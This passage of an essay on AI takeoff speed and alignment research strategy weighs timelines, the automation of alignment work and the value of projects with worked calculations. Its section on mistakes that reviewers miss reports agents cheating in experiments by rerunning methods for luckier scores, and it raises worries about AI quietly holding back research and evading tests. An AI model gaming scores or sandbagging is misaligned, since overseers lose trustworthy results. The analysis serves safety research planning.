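The threshold is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Under the same condition, the threshold falls to 13% per point if *r* is 1.2 and 8% if *r* is 1.9. The 9% estimate would fall short of the first threshold and slightly exceed the second, so it would be a mistake to plan as if either paper had settled the question.

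Chan and colleagues number more than 20 and include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, but are probably approaching it. They calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months if AI fully automated research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

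Several things could get in the way:

- **Computing power.** If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, software alone probably cannot cause an explosion. Nobody has the data to say whether they do.
- **Uneven progress.** Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost only halves, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too.
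- **Time.** Large training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot approach infinite speed unless the time needed to go round the loop quickly shrinks towards zero.

In the earlier fast scenario, takeoff lasts from June to October, so a company could finish only one three-month training run. It would need much shorter runs, or a way to keep improving one model after its main training.

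Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this kind will make progress closer to linear than exponential. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors considered similar obstacles, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can develop its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

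This evidence complicates Shlegeris's division between slow and fast takeoff. By his test, takeoff is already partly slow. AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, its faults have caused public incidents, and those companies employ people to fix them. A software explosion could still follow, in which case alignment researchers would have had the warning and industry effort of a slow takeoff but only the reaction time of a fast one. Our researcher would then have good reason to choose problems that companies neglect and to finish her work before the explosion.

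### Short and slow, long and fast

Suppose AI automates software research in 2028, but a shortage of computing power weakens the feedback loop, so that systems far beyond human experts arrive only in 2034. Methods designed for current models would probably still apply to the first dangerous ones, and developers would have six years to improve those methods. A demonstration using a very capable model would have time to influence legislation, even in the European Union, where legislation is slow. Ord's book, begun in 2027, could start to affect readers' decisions in 2032. A student who began a doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2032, although by then she might be more useful to a regulator than to a company whose AI systems do the research.

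A slow takeoff of this kind could still go badly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who gave the warning about 2027, had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually.

Now suppose that AI cannot automate research until 2040, when someone discovers a new design. By then companies have far more chips than they do today, and within four months they have systems that no human expert can understand. Field-building and theory would be the strongest choices in 2027, because people trained now could train others and there would be time for research in which each step depends on the last. A training method for today's models might be useless on the new design. Companies and governments would have learned something from thirteen years of incidents with older systems, but perhaps not about the faults that mattered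 most. Governments would need emergency rules in place before 2040, because few legislatures could write and pass them in four months.

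## What to leave to AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems may soon do much of alignment research. During a takeoff, a company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, and they might finish in months what a human researcher and her colleagues would need decades to do. Some of her work in 2027 and 2028 would then be wasted, because AI would have done it a few years later anyway. Other work would become more valuable, because the AI researchers would depend on it.

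### The case for relying on AI

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try very hard to hand alignment research to AI. Making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work, and there may be little time for it once AI speeds up its own development. Human researchers are scarce and slow. He wants people to aim first for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

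Carlsmith compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. People could work out how to build one by themselves, or they could first build safe AI researchers and finish the job with their help. He argues that building the AI researchers can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could manage the first route, they could also manage the second. The second might work even if the first is beyond them. He accepts that the second route could still fail, for example if takeoff leaves too little time to use the AI researchers.

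This is a reason to prepare for AI systems that do alignment research, but not to stop working on alignment until they arrive, since somebody has to make the early ones trustworthy. Carlsmith himself worries that talk of passing the problem to AI will hide how much human work remains. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover might seem to go well at first and make people complacent, when they already miss errors in what models produce.

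### Counting the labour

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on alignment for the three years before takeoff begins, which gives 3,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that during takeoff, AI systems do as much alignment research as 10,000 people would. That gives about 1,700 researcher-years in a two-month takeoff and 20,000 in a two-year takeoff. These numbers are invented, although 1,000 is not far above the 600 technical staff estimated for 2025.

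| Source of labour | Two-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| People, before takeoff | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| AI, if all its output is trustworthy | about 1,700 | 20,000 |
| AI, if a tenth of its output is trustworthy | about 170 | 2,000 |

If takeoff lasts two months, people do almost two thirds of the work even when every AI result is sound, so a field that waited for AI would lose most of the work it could have done. If takeoff lasts two years and the AI output is sound, AI does 87% of the work, and much of what people did beforehand matters little. But if only a tenth of the output is trustworthy, people do 60% of the useful work in the two-year case.

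The figure of 10,000 is the least certain. To match the human total in two months, AI would have to do the work of 18,000 researchers, or 180,000 if only a tenth of the output can be trusted. A large AI company might manage that, but it would also want to use the same systems and chips to make its models more capable. According to Carlsmith, the plan could fail even if the AI systems are good enough at the research, for example because it gets too little computing power, staff time or attention from company leaders.

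The table also treats all researcher-years as equal. This probably understates the value of the AI's work in one respect, because AI researchers would be studying the systems that pose the danger, while people working in 2027 have to guess what those systems will be like. It also overstates that value, because somebody has to find the tenth of the AI's work that is trustworthy. With 10,000 AI researchers and 1,000 people, each person would have to spend all their time checking the output of ten AI researchers.

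### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher, and it did far better in one than in the other.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported on AI agents' attempts to reduce ten familiar problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a goal is measured instead of doing what the user wants). Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked a small open model that had each problem and three to five public benchmarks that measured it. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

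The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. Anthropic says the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

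For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the AI because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct contest. They also started some agents from a human idea, and these did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

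Cost may matter more than whether the agents or the humans did better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

One weakness is the test for whether training damaged the models' other abilities. A method failed this test only if the damage was statistically clear, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. OpenAI has argued that an alignment tax of this kind makes developers less likely to adopt a method, so some of these methods might need more work before a company used them.

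Chen and colleagues also tried the method on something close to a commercial product, using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a weaker model, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of automated audit used for the comparison. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

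In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had given Opus 4.8 a harder kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models and more for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

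Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and did better at it than most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected. But they failed at choosing what to do. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results instead. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Each spent less than half of its model credit. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and carried on.

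Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the papers had serious faults, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

Feedback probably explains the difference between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after every attempt, so they could improve by trying many things. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth more time.

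OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. This ratio measures how long the agents run, not how much useful research they finish. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

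Outsiders can't check most of this, because OpenAI chose the measures and used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace, and it does not claim that alignment is nearly solved. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown at about the same time.

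### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Trusting only a tenth of the AI output could be reasonable even if AI gets better at research, as it presumably would. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* why the share worth trusting could stay low even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

Experts can check the answers to some research tasks, such as a proof or a piece of code. Other tasks depend on judgement, and people make systematic errors in some of them. An important example is judging how far test results from today's weak models apply to a stronger one. In most fields, researchers discover such mistakes when a prediction fails or a machine breaks. In alignment, they may discover them only after a company has released a dangerous model.

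Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make errors harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards an AI for work that its human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file in a secret safety test in a way that reveals the test to the model being tested.

Errors that many results share are the most serious problem for the labour calculation. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is secretly working against its developers, and each test would miss such a model half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and none of the tests works, the chance that they all miss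 is about 10%, about a hundred times higher. A thousand more papers based on that assumption would still leave it at about 10%.

Copies of an AI system have the same training, so they are likely to share assumptions. Twenty thousand researcher-years from them may therefore provide much less evidence than the same amount of work by people who disagree. Human researchers share assumptions too, but probably fewer.

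Deliberate cheating would make things worse. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the results the researchers reported came from cheating. They point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Carlsmith also worries that AI systems might hold back good research, which reviewers couldn't discover just by reading the systems' output.

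### Work that keeps its value

According to the labour calculation, better checking that raised the trustworthy share of AI output from 10% to 20% in the two-year takeoff would add 2,000 researcher-years, two thirds of what the whole field does in the three years before. A project that took two researcher-years would add as much labour as it used if it raised the share by a hundredth of a percentage point. In the two-month takeoff, it would need to raise the share by about an eighth of a point. Nobody knows how to predict the increase from a single project, but the required increase is small enough that our researcher should take work on better checking seriously.

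Researchers can study checking now in several ways. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether non-experts with AI help can judge work that experts have already judged. They also suggest that one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people who missed them can find them with AI help.

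In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it recognises good research or rejects everything. Our researcher could also test such reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak papers, which would help to answer that and take much less than two years.

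Turning vague problems into well-specified ones should also keep its value, because AI is already good at improving a score. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised. The agents needed several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways, and somebody had to build and check those. Some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare in current models. If our researcher wants to do direct work, building good tests for one of these failures may be a better use of her time than developing another training method for a familiar one.

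Published methods still help too. On flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals followed a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on flattery fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. So AI systems could later refine an idea that people publish in 2027, even if the systems could eventually have found it themselves.

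Finally, AI can speed up some work only so much. If AI could do each six-month step of the ten-step theory ten times faster, a step would take 18 days and the whole theory six months. That would fit into a two-year takeoff. A two-month takeoff has room for only three steps, so people would have to finish the other seven beforehand, which would take three and a half years. Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with experiments. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Lawmakers and companies also need time to act on a finding, however quickly AI produces it.

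Routine improvement of training methods against existing benchmarks is the work most likely to lose its value. Before takeoff it can still make current models safer, but a planner who expects to have useful AI researchers by 2029 should not count on her improvements lasting much beyond that year.

### Theory as the first or last thing to hand over

Conceptual research is the hardest case, because there are good arguments for handing it over early and for keeping it in human hands longest.

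Theoretical research needs few chips and no laboratory, so AI could do it as fast as it can think. It is also the work that people are least likely to finish in time. Carlsmith allows that it might be easier to automate than experimental research, because it can be evaluated without waiting for an experiment. In 2025 he already thought the best AI systems were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

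But he is more worried about checking it. People can judge some work by whether a number goes up. In physics or biology they can compare a claim with experiments, and in mathematics they can check the proof. None of these tests work for what he calls conceptual research, so people can only think about it and argue. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future have long done this without much agreement. An AI trained to satisfy such judges might learn to persuade them even when it is wrong.

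Some parts of alignment theory are harder to leave to AI than others. Suppose a theorist proposes a mathematical definition of what it means for a system to have a goal. AI could search for proofs about the definition, and people or software could check them. But no proof can settle whether the definition captures what makes a system dangerous. People will probably be able to leave the proofs to AI long before they can trust it to judge the definition.

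Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many tests on debate between AI systems, or study how well an AI's good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without a major conceptual advance that nobody can test. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will eventually require more conceptual work, which the AI researchers would help with.

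If he is wrong about the first part, the plan is circular, because the AI researchers meant to produce the theory could not be made trustworthy without it. Soares, who thinks the basic theory of alignment is missing, would probably expect this. The plan also needs time, because experiments on checking have to come before the theory that depends on them. Two years might be enough for both, but two months almost certainly would not be. Human theorists are therefore hardest to replace in a fast takeoff, but that is also when a long theoretical project begun in 2027 is most likely to be unfinished.

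A theorist can reduce that risk by clarifying the question before trying to answer it. If our researcher chose theory, she could spend her two years on one vague idea, such as what it means for a model to have a goal of its own. She would try to state it precisely and collect cases where the right answer is already clear, including some that defeat the obvious definitions. AI systems could then propose better definitions, and other people could test them against her cases without trusting the AI's judgement.

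## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives soon

A project that finishes in time may still make little difference. A training method that reaches developers before the cut-off might prevent a disaster in one scenario but change almost nothing in another, because many other people were already working on the same fault. So our researcher needs to estimate her leverage, the difference her work would make, for each timeline she thinks possible.

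She then multiplies it by the probability of that timeline. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that companies automate AI research early and a 40% chance that they do it late, and thinks her work would matter three times as much in the early case. The early case then counts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the late case for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should lean towards the early case even though it is half as likely. If a colleague rejects her plan, it helps to find out whether they dispute the 20% or the 3. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks people have paid far more attention to how likely each timeline is than to how much they could achieve in it.

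### Reasons to plan for an early arrival

Replying to Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people in the field, weighted by how good they are, should focus on short ones. One reason is that few people now work on the risk, so each of them matters more. Delaney makes the same point and adds that the world is not taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, so the people who do have outsized influence. Ord had already accepted some of this in his essay, writing that current neglect raises the value of direct work done now, in some cases by more than the chance of finishing too late reduces it.

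Greenblatt also thinks it is easier to plan work for a situation that resembles the present. If AI research is automated by 2028, the companies, training methods and politicians involved will mostly be today's. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, and that by 2035 American export controls on chips may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own.

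Even near-term predictions can miss, though. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a 2020 forum question about leverage, Kokotajlo guessed who would build transformative AI if it came within seven years, giving OpenAI 40%, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. Those seven years are nearly over, and one of the front-runners is Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote.

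Greenblatt's third reason is that short timelines are more dangerous, and most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of taking over if it arrives in the earliest third of our researcher's distribution and a 5% chance if it arrives later. Then three quarters of the total takeover risk falls in that earliest third. Delaney calls this the firefighting argument and suggests that, for someone who thinks the overall risk is low, the typical catastrophe might come only a fifth of the way into the distribution.

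Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well if AI turns out to be slow, and rarely to do much harm. He thinks that, in practice, work aimed at long timelines transfers less well if AI arrives soon. Skills seem to transfer well, though a method built for today's models may not. I also expect some harm from urgency, because a company that believes AI is imminent has an excuse to race for it.

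Delaney adds that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is easier than the reverse, except for slow projects such as building a community. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives roughly three times the weight to worlds where AI arrives before 2029.

### Reasons to plan for a later one

Longer timelines give people time to accumulate money, colleagues and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which provided much of the field's early funding, has grown 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size from 2027 to 2035. Donors had committed $46 billion by 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. Correcting for this lowers the annual growth in committed money from 37% to 24%.

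A movement that is six times larger can reduce more risk in total, but each researcher in it probably matters less because she has six times as many colleagues. Growth raises her own leverage only if she caused some of it, for example by training people who went on to train others. Growth can therefore make a mentor's work more valuable if AI arrives late, but make the work of someone developing a training method alone more valuable if AI arrives soon.

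Better understanding is another advantage of waiting. AI that arrives in 2035 or 2045 would follow eight to eighteen more years of science than AI that arrives in 2027, and current AI systems might speed up that science. But one of the answers to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggested that this roughly cancels out, because we already know a good deal about what AI will look like if it is near, and would need several years to reach that level of knowledge if it is far away. The person who gave this answer was not sure, and neither am I, but it weakens the idea that a long timeline is a pure gain in knowledge.

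Delaney also notes that many people in the field are junior and will be far more influential in ten years. One person who answered Kokotajlo in 2020 planned only for timelines longer than four years because they expected to have little influence before then. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates also has a reason to prefer plans that can succeed after it leaves office in January 2029.

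### Where effort moves the odds most

Two of the arguments on Delaney's list use risk to reach opposite conclusions. The firefighting argument favors working on short timelines because that is where the danger is. Under the other, which he calls playing to your outs, someone who expects disaster should concentrate on the worlds where success is possible, which are probably the ones with more time. Kokotajlo had reasoned this way in 2020. He thought that if humanity had a 1% chance of success without early warnings of danger and a 10% chance with them, he would raise the overall chance more by preparing for the worlds with warnings.

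Delaney mentions the logistic success curve, a model that can represent both arguments. In this model, a given effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. The table shows how many percentage points a hypothetical effort that raises the odds by a tenth would add to the chance of avoiding takeover.

| Planner | Chance of success, early AI | Chance of success, late AI | Gain if early | Gain if late |
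|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 95% | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| In between | 40% | 60% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Pessimist | 5% | 30% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

All three planners think early AI is more dangerous, but in this model effort helps most where the chance of success is close to even. The optimist should therefore work on short timelines and the pessimist on long ones, while the planner in between has no reason to prefer either. Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore holds until the risk is well past one half, and he says the claim is sensitive to his views on risk. The model is a simplification, and the optimist's preference would weaken if early AI left so little time that the same effort could barely change the chance of success.

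People also disagree about which timelines are riskier. Forethought thinks risk is probably lower on long timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and takeoff will probably be slower. Its main doubt is that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing first, so they acquire a detailed grasp of human values, which a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would lack. AI that arrives soon would more likely be built this way. In contrast, an answer in the 2020 discussion listed existing methods as harder to make safe than more principled ones that might replace them.

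Kokotajlo's argument about warnings also depended on takeoff speed. At the time, he expected long timelines to bring faster takeoffs with fewer warnings, so he counted warnings as a reason to work on short timelines. If Forethought is right that long timelines bring slower takeoffs, the same argument favours working on long ones.

### Taylor and MacAskill's estimate

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that the considerations above leave out how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is a good one, and its quality may also depend on when AI arrives.

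They divide the effect of any work into two parts, and the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula in a footnote. In simpler notation,

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *V*₀ + *P*₁ × (*V*₁ − *V*₀).

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *V* is the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The subscript 0 means without the work, and 1 means with it. The part before the plus sign, called takeover impact, comes from making a takeover less likely. The part after it, called trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if humans stay in charge, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Most alignment research aims at takeover impact.

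They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- **End of 2027.** One of the current American front-runners almost certainly gets there first. Software drives a rapid takeoff, and few governments or industries outside software have adopted much AI.
- **End of 2035.** America probably still leads, but China might, and new companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. The world has had a decade to get used to AI at about the current level.
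- **End of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is slower, and there may be a long period in which people can put human-level AI to work on the problem.

Taylor and MacAskill then each estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI did not take over. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, and multiplied the chances of clearing four obstacles to it. Each chance assumes that humanity has cleared the obstacles above it. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

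| Obstacle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| War, pandemic or another catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Nobody with good enough values has power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People lock in bad ideas, or cannot bargain with others who have different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
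| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of an overwhelming lead over every other country, and a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and a 22% chance of a coup if it gets one. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the top row. By 2035 the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared, but China's chance of leading rises to 30%. By 2045 China's chance is 50%, which cancels the benefit of the extra preparation.

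The thresholds follow from the bottom row. On Taylor's numbers, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.27 in the 2035 scenario and 0.21 in the 2027 scenario, so work aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk by 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much to be worth the same. On MacAskill's numbers, the values are 0.068 and 0.044, so it has to cut the risk by 54% more. If our researcher could cut the risk by one point in the 2035 scenario, she should prefer 2027 only if she could cut it by about 1.3 points there on Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. These thresholds assume that the two scenarios are equally likely. If she thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

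Taylor's figure for 2045 seems to contain an arithmetic error, since her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. With that correction, work aimed at 2045 would have to remove about 75% more risk than work aimed at 2035, not the 93% more she gives. The comparison between 2027 and 2035 doesn't change.

In the 2027 scenario, Taylor values the future about five times as highly as MacAskill does, yet they reach fairly similar thresholds because only the ratio between scenarios matters for timing. The absolute value does matter for the choice between the two kinds of impact, since there is much more room to improve a future worth only 0.044 of what it could be than one worth 0.21.

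### How far to trust the thresholds

Taylor and MacAskill call the note rough and think its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Taylor describes most of her figures as guesses she cannot fully explain. They had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, because short ones seem chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China's growing influence. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They want readers to conclude that the calculation should include the value of the future.

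Their table supports this caution. Nearly all of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two obstacles, which are the hardest to estimate. If we keep the 2027 figures for those two and change only the others, the 2035 future is just 4% better on Taylor's numbers and 6% better on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill say short timelines lower the value of the future mainly by raising the risk that a few people seize power. In the table, this risk has only a small effect on the top row, so it must act mostly through the third row, since both think a group of, say, 100 rulers is less likely to include anyone with good values.

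I would therefore treat 29% and 54% as a rough guide to the size of the effect, which is modest beside the differences in leverage that the other arguments imply. At the 21% annual growth estimated earlier for technical safety organisations, the field would be about 4.6 times larger at the end of 2035 than at the end of 2027. If each researcher's contribution shrank in proportion, the same work would do 4.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario. Our researcher starts in January 2027, so only the first of her two years falls before the deadline, which cuts the advantage to about 2.3 times. That still exceeds both thresholds, but not if she thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035. Contributions may also shrink more slowly than the field grows, which would further weaken the case for 2027.

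### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the thresholds, and advise them to focus on shorter timelines. Many of these people already work at or with the leading AI companies, so those companies are more likely to adopt a new safety method. That influence will probably fade if a government takes over AI development or China takes the lead.

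Taylor and MacAskill recommend that funders focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. If AI arrives soon, the safety community is likely to be rich, because many of its donors have invested in AI companies. But with so little time to train people, it would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. If AI arrives closer to 2035, funders could scale up gradually. They might also be able to pay for AI researchers, which can be copied at the same level of skill, without having to search for candidates. Using AI researchers this way depends on a takeoff slow enough that there is a period when they are both good and still under control.

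The advice about funding assumes that a donor has a great deal of money. Someone with $200,000 to give in 2027 could pay a year's salary for a researcher who has no other funding, without the difficulty of spending billions. Her position is much closer to an individual researcher's than to a large donor's.

For work on trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because such work matters only if there is no takeover, and they think a takeover is less likely when AI comes late. Greenblatt finds this the most sympathetic counterargument. He currently doubts both that a large share of effort should go to improving the future and that such work has more leverage on long timelines, but he is very uncertain.

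Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on short timelines are a bit stronger overall. He suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He calls this rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every timeline. He also thinks people with identical forecasts should specialise differently, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

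### The four projects

A reader of Delaney's post pointed out that general considerations like these leave people to work out what to do, and asked for a grid of projects against timelines. The table below is an attempt at one for our researcher's four projects. The ratings show how much difference each project would make in each scenario, ignoring how likely the scenario is. They are judgements, and other people could reasonably disagree with several of them.

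| Project | AI research automated by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | High, if a developer can adopt it within months | Medium: more people working on it, and models may have changed | Low: the design is probably different |
| Demonstration | High for company staff, low for lawmakers | High: there is time to legislate | Low: the evidence is long out of date |
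| Mentoring | Low, unless the newcomer helps finish something urgent | High | High, if the people she trains stay and train others |
| Theory | Low: unfinished | Medium | High, if few others have taken it up |

The training method benefits most from predictability, because she can test it on models very similar to the ones that would matter. It benefits less from neglect than Greenblatt's argument suggests, unless she picks a fault that companies wouldn't fix themselves.

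The value of the demonstration depends on its audience. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, US government policy work on almost all timelines, and policy work in China or middle powers mainly on longer ones. The table rates lawmakers low in the 2027 column because legislation is slow, though an official who already has the power to act might still use the evidence. Delaney's point about politics also affects the demonstration more than the other projects. If the present US administration will not listen, the researcher could aim the demonstration at company staff now or at whoever takes office in 2029, and those audiences call for quite different experiments.

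Mentoring is the clearest case of growth that the researcher causes herself, so the argument for long timelines depends mostly on it. But if she is new to the field, she might mentor much better in 2032 than in 2027, which is a reason to spend these two years on her own research even if she expects AI to come late.

Multiplier argues that research aimed at long timelines is worth less because more people will be working on the problem by then, and because researchers today have to guess what the situation will look like. This is a serious objection to designing a training method for the models of 2040. It seems weaker against theory, which aims for results that hold for any capable system and so depends less on the guess. Companies also have little reason to fund theory, so few people might be working on it in 2040, even in a much larger field.

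## Comparing four projects with numbers

If our researcher replaces ratings of "High" and "Low" with rough numbers, she can calculate how much better a slow project has to be before she should choose it. She can also see which of her guesses the choice depends on.

### The formula

The calculation for Ord's book multiplied its value with no deadline by the chance that the cut-off had not yet come. To compare projects of different kinds, it helps to split the value with no deadline into two parts:

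value = size of payoff × leverage × chance of paying off before the cut-off date

The size of the payoff is the average amount of useful work the project delivers, counting the chance that it fails. A project with a large payoff can still have low leverage, for example if it produces a training method that every developer would have found within weeks anyway.

The simplest way to estimate the chance is to assume a constant hazard rate. If the median cut-off date is *M* years away, the rate is ln 2 / *M*, and the chance that the cut-off has not come after *L* years is

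e^(−*L* × ln 2 / *M*) = 2^(−*L*/*M*).

The chance that the cut-off has not yet arrived therefore halves every *M* years. If it has not arrived, its chance of arriving within the next year is about 21% for a three-year median, 7% for a ten-year median and 2% for a thirty-year median.

The next table uses illustrative lags of three months for the demonstration, six months for the training method, two years for training a researcher and eight years for the theory. The first two lags are optimistic, because RLHF took 43 months to reach a product and a demonstration that has to lead to a new law would probably take a year or more.

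| Project | Lag | Chance of being in time, 3-year median | 10-year median | 30-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 months | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Training method | 6 months | 89% | 97% | 99% |
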